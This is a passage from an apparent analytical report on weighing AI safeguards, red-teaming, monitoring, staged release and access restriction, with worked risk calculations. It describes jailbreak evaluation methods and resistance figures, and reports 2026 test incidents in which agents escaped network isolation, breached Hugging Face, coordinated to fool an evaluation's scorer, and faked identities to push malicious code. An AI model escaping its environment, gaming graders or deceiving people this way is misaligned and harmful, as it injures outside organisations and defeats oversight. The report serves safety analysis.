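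The effect of safeguards also depends on whether they delay attackers once or repeatedly. Persistent attackers can easily absorb a one-off delay, so recurring delays are much better at stopping them. Suppose safeguards take up half of every novice's time throughout an attempt. Someone who will spend a year then gets only six months of useful work out of the model. If that gives a 2.5 per cent chance of success, and the six weeks available to the three-month group give 0.3 per cent, the remaining uplift is 0.21. This is lower than with a one-off delay of four months, even though the three-month group now spends only six weeks on evasion.

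### Account bans and identity checks

The hypothetical developer bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and checks identities so that a banned user can't easily open a new one. Testing bans together with the other safeguards would make the results less reliable, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses and their results vary more.

Clymer and colleagues therefore propose two separate evaluations. In the main one, the system notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, but lets them keep their accounts. In the other, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks, and the time this takes determines the size of the penalty. Red-teamers can't break the law to do this, so experts estimate how much faster a criminal would be. The developer needs to repeat this second evaluation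 only when the identity checks change.

Suppose a red-teamer fulfils a set of requests in 20 hours and would have lost four accounts in the process. If each replacement account takes three days to get, the total time is 12 days plus the 20 hours. If each takes one hour, the total is 24 hours. The same classifier therefore slows attackers far more when identity checks are strict, and a developer that tested the classifier alone would miss most of its value.

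The evaluation needs a similar adjustment to account for weaknesses being fixed after release. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and a novice can make good use of only about three answers a day. Otherwise, a red-teamer who finds a weakness could use it to fulfil the whole list of requests before the next update. During the evaluation, the developer therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

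The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes developers testing controls both individually and in combination, because controls that each work correctly can still leave gaps between them that separate tests can miss.

### Who should do the attacking

The calculation depends on the red team's skill and effort. If its members are lazy or unskilled, they will take a long time to get past the safeguards, and the developer will conclude that novices would take a long time too. Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and to have at least as much money, information and access to the model.

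The red team's incentives also matter. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public can take part through a bounty programme, which pays only for fulfilled requests. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the developer, because shareholders gain when the model launches.

Experts write the list of harmful requests. The developer keeps it from the staff who build the safeguards, because they might otherwise tailor the safeguards to those requests. Red-teamers can attempt the requests in any order and submit any number of answers, but no more than one every five minutes. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

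Most of these rules make the red team's job easier than a novice's would be. That is sensible in a safety case, which has to show that the risk is below a limit even on pessimistic assumptions, but comparing measures requires central estimates. If red-teamers get past the safeguards in two months but real novices would take four, the safeguards in the example prevent 0.48 successes a year, not 0.38. Someone who compares the pessimistic figure for safeguards with a central figure for access restriction will underrate safeguards.

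The model also counts only attackers' time. But the hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the authorities, and a novice who fears arrest may give up long before running out of patience. Leaving out this deterrent effect also understates the value of the safeguards.

The model's simplifying assumption that attempts are independent works in the other direction, because attackers can share what they find. If one person spends two months finding a way past the safeguards and publishes it, the next person may need only an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and recommend choosing inputs cautious enough to compensate.

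### Noticing that safeguards have failed

A developer can't rule out that somebody will publish a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. So in the safety case, the red team keeps working after release and watches social media and black markets for new methods. The developer also offers rewards for reported jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

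The one-month figure is arbitrary, as the paper says. To check whether a month would be fast enough, the paper simulates the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With its example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the limit, because novices who start using the jailbreak still have a lot of work to do. A developer that reacted within a month would have two months to spare.

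In the example with 100 novices, a complete failure of the safeguards would raise expected successes from 0.48 to 0.86 a year. Even if the rise were immediate, a failure lasting one month would add only about 0.03 expected successes, compared with 0.38 for one lasting a year. Noticing and fixing the failure within a month instead of a year would therefore prevent about 0.35 expected successes, nearly as many as the safeguards prevent in a year.

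The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A widely publicised one might attract people who would otherwise never have tried, and risk would then rise faster. And if the jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month is far too slow. The paper leaves such fast harms as an open problem.

### Catching an attacker in time

Monitoring individual users raises the same issue of speed. Its value depends on the chance of detecting misuse, how long detection takes and how quickly the provider or the police respond. Suppose an attack takes *L* days from the first suspicious use of the model to the harm, monitoring has a chance *q* of detecting it each day, and stopping it takes a further *d* days. The chance of stopping it in time is

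$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{L-d}$$

if *L* is greater than *d*, and zero otherwise. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each day, the results are as follows.

| Time from first suspicious use to harm | Chance of stopping it if the response takes one day | If the response takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 10 days | 37% | 0 |
| 60 days | 95% | 79% |
| 180 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A mediocre monitor can be very effective against a long campaign because it has many chances to detect the attacker. If an attack takes only a day, even a perfect monitor is too late unless it can block the model's reply or the response to its alert is almost immediate.

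These figures assume that every attacker runs the same risk of detection each day. Suppose instead that half of the attackers each run a 10 per cent daily risk and the other half run none. The average daily risk is still 5 per cent, but the chance of stopping a 60-day attack with a one-day response falls from 95 to 50 per cent. An auditor who knows only the average would badly overestimate what monitoring adds.

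In a long-running crime, the harm also accumulates gradually, so late detection still helps. If a scam would do the same damage every day for 100 days, and monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of detecting it each day and stopping it two days later, monitoring prevents 78 per cent of the damage on average. If the criminals instead did all the damage in a single irreversible act, monitoring that detected it only afterwards would prevent none of it. Detection could still help the police find the criminals, stop a second attack and lead the developer to fix the gap in its safeguards. But these benefits are usually smaller than the benefit of preventing the harm, particularly if the act kills many people.

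The time available to detect misuse and respond ends when the harm occurs, which may be long after the attacker last used the model. Someone could get all the answers they need for a biological weapon in one day and then spend months in a laboratory. Banning the account the next morning would achieve little, but calling the police might prevent the attack. This is a reason to keep logs, which the Frontier Model Forum says can reveal patterns that real-time systems miss, though keeping them also means storing the private conversations of many innocent people.

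False alarms also create a practical problem, because harmless users far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious harm. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would flag 90 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take about 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. With only one reviewer, the company would often respond too late, even if the monitor flagged dangerous accounts immediately.

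Milder responses reduce this problem, since they don't need a human decision each time. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A user flagged by mistake then gets some unnecessary refusals but keeps the account. The Frontier Model Forum describes a scale of responses, from blocking a reply to ending a session, human review and, in severe cases, contacting the police.

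### How strong current safeguards are

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures safeguards by how long AISI's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. The experts jailbroke the earlier model in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

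That improvement was not typical. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI researcher Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097), and attributed the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies had put into their defences.

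We can use the time-cost model to estimate roughly what seven hours of expert effort might be worth. If we guess that a novice needs ten times as long, the delay is about two working weeks, or half a month. For the 100 novices in the example, that delay reduces the uplift by about a fifth, from 0.73 to about 0.59 successes a year. Ten minutes of expert effort would take a novice less than two hours and make almost no difference. Account bans would add to both delays.

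*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost in money instead of time. In July 2026, the team at the research organisation FAR.AI tested four flagship models with 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak methods and 500 that experts put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or hacking.

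| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

Both prices are tiny compared with the $30,000 budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, but they are for an attacker who already has a toolkit like FAR.AI's. A novice would have to build one or find someone who had built one.

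The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that the other two models are secure. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The methods can combine in more than 100 million ways, so if the trials were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these attacks are often more powerful. AISI's experts, who could invent new methods, succeeded against every system they tried, although their report covers only models released up to October 2025.

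Even the best safeguards on one model achieve less when other models are easier to misuse. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail with one model could try others. If a rival model is just as useful to them and its safeguards take an afternoon to bypass, the two-month delay in the example prevents almost nothing, because novices will use the rival. The first model's safeguards regain their value if the rival's developer strengthens its own, or if the first model is much more capable than any other available.

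Developers often report the share of attacks that their models refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. If each try against a model had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made ten tries would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time against Astra and more than 99 per cent of the time against Sol.

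Refusals delay an attacker more when they lead to bans. An attacker would face about 11 refusals on average before succeeding with Astra, but only one or two with Sol. Suppose one refusal in five leads to a ban and a new account takes three days to get. The first success would then take an average of about six and a half days with Astra and less than one day with Sol. The improvement in refusals would add very little delay if banned users could open a new account in minutes.

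The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives another rate, from developers' tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. These attacks often target another person's AI agent, so the figure doesn't directly measure how easily someone can misuse a model through their own account.

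There is much less evidence on how well monitoring detects real misuse. Providers don't know how many attackers they have missed, so they can't calculate a detection rate from the ones they have caught. If auditors planted 50 fake cases of misuse and a monitor caught 45, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 78 to 97 per cent, provided real attackers behaved like the auditors. Bengio and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence on safeguards in general partly to how quickly developers release new models, which makes realistic evaluation difficult.

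Response times are easier to measure. In July 2026, AISI contained an incident involving its own test agents within about an hour of discovering it. That hour doesn't include the time the agents were active before anyone noticed. The incident was a malfunction, but response times for misuse also leave out the time before discovery.

Newer safeguards may also obstruct users less often without becoming much weaker. Anthropic says this of the safeguards in Fable 5.2. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5 model, notes that the trigger rate of safety classifiers on one benchmark had dropped from 42 to 5 per cent, while measures of resistance to attack had changed little.

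## Estimating the effect on accidents

The expected harm from accidents in a year is the product of four factors:

$$H = U \times f \times m \times D$$

where *U* is the number of uses, *f* the failure rate per use, *m* the chance that nobody catches a failure before it does damage, and *D* the damage per uncaught failure.

Suppose people use an AI agent 100 million times a day and it makes a dangerous mistake once in a million uses. Users catch 90 per cent of the mistakes in time, and each of the rest causes $10,000 of damage. With these invented numbers, the agent makes ten uncaught mistakes a day, which cause $36.5 million of damage a year.

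| Measure | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | *f* | The developer repairs the faults that the test finds |
| Access restriction | *U*, sometimes *D* | Fewer people use the model, or nobody uses it where mistakes are expensive |
| Staged release | *U* at first, then *f* | Few people use the model while the developer looks for faults and repairs them |
| Monitoring | *m* | People or software stop a failure before it does damage |

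A general restriction is usually a poor way to prevent ordinary accidents. In the example, the expected harm per use is *f* × *m* × *D*, or a tenth of a cent. Preventing a use also gives up its value, so restricting the agent makes sense only if the average use is worth less than a tenth of a cent.

Restricting particular uses can be much better. Suppose an agent is used 100 million times a day and 1 per cent of the uses involve making payments. The agent fails in ten of every million payments, and each uncaught failure costs $100,000. Elsewhere it fails once in a million uses, and a failure costs $10. If nobody catches any failures, payments cause $1 million of damage a day and everything else causes about $1,000. Barring the agent from payments would remove 99.9 per cent of the harm and keep 99 per cent of the uses. An analyst who multiplied the average failure rate by the average stakes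 of a use would not see that payments cause nearly all the harm, and would estimate the total at $110,000 a day.

These calculations assume that the developer knows *f*. If the agent in the first example actually failed 300 times in a million uses, the expected harm would be 30 cents per use and restricting it might make sense. A developer can run thousands of tests without finding out whether this rate or the one assumed in the example is closer to the truth.

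### What a clean test can rule out

If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

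| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Ten thousand clean runs therefore can't exclude a failure rate that would produce 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test doesn't provide evidence of that.

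If the model fails once in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Repairing the fault changes the model, so strictly speaking the developer has to start counting trials again.

The rule also applies only if the trials resemble real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that statistical predictions hold only for tasks drawn from the same set as the test. Running 100 prompts 100 times each produces 10,000 runs but little evidence about other prompts. The rule fails completely if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. If graders notice only half of the failures, the bound after 10,000 apparently clean runs rises to 0.06 per cent.

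Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of clean operation, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates together, because the programs may fail on the same inputs and tests can't establish that they don't. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another has the same problem, because the checker may overlook the mistakes that the model tends to make.

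Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for some time without failing, and we know almost nothing else about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about even. More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *k* will also be free of failures is *n*/(*n* + *k*). After 10,000 runs without a failure, a service used 100 million times a day would have about a one in 10,000 chance of getting through its first day without one. Knowing how a system works can justify more confidence, but engineers understand much less about how a language model works internally than they do about ordinary software.

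RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Road accidents in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

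AI developers can collect trials much faster than that. A service used 100 million times a day produces 300 million trials in three days, but only after the developer has released the model.

### Forecasting failures that a test doesn't produce

The rule of three treats each run as a pass or a failure, so it ignores how close a model came to answering a request it refused. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures in deployment from a much smaller test.

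Researchers measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of a specific response directly, even when it is one in a billion. For behaviour that can take many forms, they have to sample many responses and count how many show it.

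Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises. If *Q(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q(n)* falls by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose *Q* is one in 100 million for the top query in 100, and one in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the top query in 10,000 will produce a failure one time in 100, and the top query in 100,000 one time in ten. A developer could predict these failures from the elicitation probabilities in a test of 1,000 queries, even though the test would probably show no failures.

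The method fits this trend to the ten highest values in the test and extrapolates. Jones and colleagues checked it on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. It underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

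Another of their experiments is closer to accidents. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They predicted how often the model would prefer that answer across a larger set of instructions, using only test samples in which it never had. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, and the simpler method's by more than 10,000.

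An elevenfold error is tolerable if the forecast is one failure a month and the developer could accept a thousand, but it makes the forecast useless if those two numbers are close. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a large service may need forecasts for a millionfold increase, and multiple-choice answers may not predict well what an agent does on a computer. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the real ones. They also had to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can't predict a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

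Later work tackles the related problem of finding examples of rare failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for getting a model to produce realistic transcripts that contain a chosen behaviour, such as profanity or switching language. It scores them on efficiency, realism and how much of the range of possible failures they cover. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes the model on the samples that show it. The baseline needs the most sampling for rare failures, which matter most here. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses takes about a million samples per example. Even a perfect method of this kind would only show what a failure looks like, and the developer would still need to estimate how often it happens.

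### Staged release as a test

A developer can get a much larger sample by releasing the model to a small share of users first. If a service has 100 million uses a day, giving a new model to a random 1 per cent of users produces a million uses a day, or 30 million in 30 days. If none of those uses fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10 million, or ten failures a day at full scale. Because these are real uses, they also avoid the problem of unrealistic test questions, as long as the chosen users resemble the rest. A random sample is better than volunteers, who may be more skilled or careful than the average user.

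This calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If users report only one failure in 100, then 30 million uses without a report can't exclude a failure rate of one in 100,000, or 1,000 failures a day at full scale. Some failures also take longer than thirty days to show up. If an agent writes a faulty tax calculation in May, nobody may find out until the following year.

Widening access quickly saves time if failures are obvious. A developer could move from 1 per cent to 10 per cent after one day without failures. After a second such day, it would have seen 11 million uses in total, and the bound would be 27 failures a day at full scale. Reaching the same bound at 1 per cent would take 11 days. If failures take weeks to notice, the developer has to hold each stage for weeks.

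Whether a stage is worthwhile depends on what it delays. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the new model has a fault that causes one failure in 100,000 uses. Also suppose that each failure costs $10,000 and that the developer needs ten days to notice and fix the fault.

- With an immediate full release, the fault would cause 10,000 failures and $100 million of damage.
- With a 1 per cent stage, it would cause 100 failures and $1 million of damage.
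- Allowing for the 5 per cent chance that the fault exists, the stage prevents an expected $4.95 million of damage.

Over 30 days, however, the stage keeps the new model from being used nearly three billion times. It is worthwhile only if each use of the new model would be worth less than about 0.17 cents more than a use of the old one. A ten-day stage would catch the same fault while preventing only a third as many uses of the new model.

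Staged release works badly for failures that are very rare and very severe. Suppose a failure does $1 billion of damage and happens once in 10 billion uses, or about every 100 days at full scale. Limiting use to 1 per cent of full scale for the first 30 days reduces the expected damage in that period from $300 million to $3 million. But the failure has only a 0.3 per cent chance of occurring during the stage, so the developer will almost certainly see no problem, release the model fully and face the whole risk from then on. If the failure does occur during the stage, it still does $1 billion of damage. For failures like this, the developer has to rely on tests in which the damage isn't real, or on keeping the model away from systems where it could do that much harm.

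### Accidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, testing itself caused accidents when agents under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real people and organisations outside the tests.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal test of how well models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability. From 8 July, agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while trying to solve their assigned tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

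OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They admit that these agents were often unreliable.

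Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that worked longer were more likely to look for a way out. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using tools and systems in ways the company hadn't intended.

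The accident model assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on how many agents are running. In this case it did, because agents joined in after finding messages from others, and together they did things that none could have done alone. Testing one agent ten thousand times would not have revealed this, and a 1 per cent rollout might not have either.

Anthropic's accidents were rarer and had a simpler cause. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to The Indian Express. The test environments, which an outside company ran, were misconfigured and connected to the internet. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. An OpenAI model attacked a real website in a separate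 test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario. A single mistake by a shared supplier can therefore cause accidents at several developers.

AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror what a real attacker could use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, calls the attempts unsuccessful and says that no real-world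 harm resulted as far as the institute knows.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the possible causes AISI identified include the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, while AISI's rate was about one in 12. The two figures come from different tests, and AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, so the gap doesn't measure how careful each organisation was. But it does show that *f* depends strongly on the conditions. OpenAI's preliminary experiments also suggest this. When it gave models the instructions and software it uses in its Codex coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell in some cases to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. A failure rate from a test with the safeguards off may therefore greatly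 overstate the rate among ordinary customers.

### Subtracting the cost from the test's value

Harm done during testing counts towards *C_T*, the cost term in the value of information formula. If a test has *n* runs, each with a chance *q* of an incident that does damage *D_T* on average, the expected damage is *n* × *q* × *D_T*, which is added to the cost of staff and computing.

In the earlier worked example, restricting access cost 10 per cent of the damage from releasing a dangerous model, and the test was worth 3.6 per cent of that damage. If the damage is $1 billion, the test is worth $36 million before costs. Suppose the test takes 1,000 runs. At Anthropic's rate, the developer should expect about 0.02 incidents, which would cost about $1 million even at $50 million each. At AISI's rate, it should expect about 82 incidents if nobody stops the test, and the test is worth running only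 if they do less than about $440,000 of damage each. AISI's incidents apparently did much less damage than that, but breaking into a company's production systems, as OpenAI's agents did, could easily do more.

Incidents matter most for tests that were barely worth running. Each extra run also adds to the risk while providing less information than the one before.

Pauses in testing after an incident are a further drawback. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and was ready to resume most of its testing only around 1 October, about two months later. Any developer that released a model during these pauses may have done so with less evidence.

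The incidents were also useful because they revealed behaviour that developers would rather discover in a test than after release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, argued in The Indian Express that AISI exists to find such behaviour. This is a fair point about AISI's test, where staff noticed the problem quickly and little harm followed. It is weaker for OpenAI's test, because Hugging Face suffered the breach before OpenAI learned anything from it.

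### Changes to testing environments

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

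Since then, OpenAI has tightened limits on outgoing connections and put risky workloads behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that one failure is less likely to let an agent out. It is also extending software that checks models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is much easier to design a monitor for a known incident than for a new one.

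Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them.

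In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it only short-lived passwords and permissions, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards, which testers often switch off.

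In the accident model, blocking connections lowers the chance an agent can reach a real target, and live monitoring lowers *m*. Both reduce *C_T*, but they may make the test less informative. AISI allowed internet access because attackers have it, and an agent that can't download a tool may fail at an attack it could carry out in the real world. Testers can recover some of the lost sensitivity by supplying tools and copies of websites inside the closed environment. This takes work, and they may leave out something a real attacker would find.

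## Comparing testing and restriction in one calculation

Testing and access restriction make each other more valuable, because a developer can use tests to find dangerous models and then restrict them. Comparing the two measures therefore takes a calculation that includes both.

### The worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. The inputs below are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

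- There is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. A dangerous model does 1,000 of harm if it is public, and a harmless one does none.
- Restricting access leaves 5 per cent of the harm, or 50.
- A test costs 5. It flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones.
- Restricting access costs 60 in a cheap case and 200 in a costly one, mostly in lost legitimate use. The cost is the same whether or not the model is dangerous.

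The earlier example of a test's value used the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, but assumed that restriction prevents all the damage and left out the cost of the test.

If the developer does nothing, the expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If it restricts access without testing, the expected harm falls to 0.2 × 50 = 10. The restriction itself adds a loss of 60 in the low-loss case and 200 in the high-loss case, for totals of 70 and 210. This is called a standing restriction here because it applies whatever a test might show.

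The developer could instead run the test and restrict access only if the result is positive. We call this a triggered restriction, and it has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Access | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged | 16% | Restricted | 50 | 8 |
| Dangerous but missed | 4% | Public | 1,000 | 40 |
| Harmless but flagged | 8% | Restricted | 0 | 0 |
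| Harmless and passed | 72% | Public | 0 | 0 |

Expected harm is 48, and five sixths of it comes from dangerous models that the test misses. The developer restricts access 24 per cent of the time and always runs the test, which costs 5. The total loss is 48 + 0.24 × 60 + 5 = 67.4 if restriction costs 60, and 48 + 0.24 × 200 + 5 = 101 if it costs 200.

In general, the expected loss from a triggered restriction is

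$$L = p\,[\,s\,r\,D + (1-s)\,D\,] + [\,p\,s + (1-p)\,f\,]\,C + C_T$$

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *D* the harm it does if public, *r* the share of harm left under restriction, *s* the test's sensitivity, *f* its false-positive rate, *C* the cost of restricting and *C_T* the cost of the test.

| Option | Expected harm | Total loss, cheap case | Total loss, costly case |
|---|---|---|---|
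| Release without testing | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Test, then release whatever the result | 200 | 205 | 205 |
| Standing restriction | 10 | 70 | 210 |
| Test, with a standing restriction | 10 | 75 | 215 |
| Triggered restriction | 48 | 67.4 | 101 |

A triggered restriction has the lowest total loss in both cases, but the test reduces the loss much more in the costly case. In the cheap case, the best option without a test is a standing restriction, so the test reduces the loss by 70 − 67.4 = 2.6. In the costly case, the best option without a test is to release the model, so the test reduces the loss by 200 − 101 = 99.

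The test reduces expected harm in the costly case, from 200 to 48, but increases it in the cheap case, from 10 to 48, because the developer now releases some dangerous models that it would otherwise have restricted. The test is still worthwhile overall in the cheap case because it saves 40.6 in restriction costs, after subtracting its own cost, which is more than the 38 in added harm. But a developer that looked only at the total would miss that the savings go to the developer and its legitimate customers, while the added harm falls on other people. A regulator that gives those people extra weight could reasonably insist on a standing restriction.

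### When the test pays

In the cheap case, the gain of 2.6 is small enough that a slightly worse test would wipe it out. With the other inputs fixed, the loss from a triggered restriction depends on sensitivity as follows:

$$L = 209.8 - 178\,s$$

Setting this equal to 70, the loss from a standing restriction, gives a break-even sensitivity of 139.8 ÷ 178, or about 79 per cent. A developer whose test catches 78 per cent of dangerous models should skip the test and restrict every model. Even at 80 per cent sensitivity, testing leads to a greater loss than a standing restriction if the test flags more than about 15 per cent of harmless models.

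In the costly case, the loss is 221 − 150*s*, which the developer compares with 200. The test is worth running if its sensitivity is above 14 per cent. Even at that sensitivity, a positive result would raise the chance of danger from 20 to 26 per cent, enough to justify a restriction, which is worthwhile in this case whenever the chance of danger exceeds 21 per cent.

The same calculation shows which policy is best at other restriction costs. A standing restriction is best below about 57, and a triggered one is best between about 57 and 612. Above that, the developer should release the model without testing it, because even a positive result wouldn't justify restricting it. The low-cost case is barely inside the range where testing is worthwhile, so the test adds little there.

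### Dividing the credit

These figures treat the test as the last measure added, but we could also start with the test and then add the ability to restrict. Without that ability the test changes nothing, so it contributes −5. We then attribute the whole improvement that follows to the restriction, including the part that depends on the test.

Game theorists deal with this kind of problem using the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group achieves together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in his 1953 doctoral dissertation, according to Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*. You consider every order in which the members could join, record how much each one adds on joining, and average the results:

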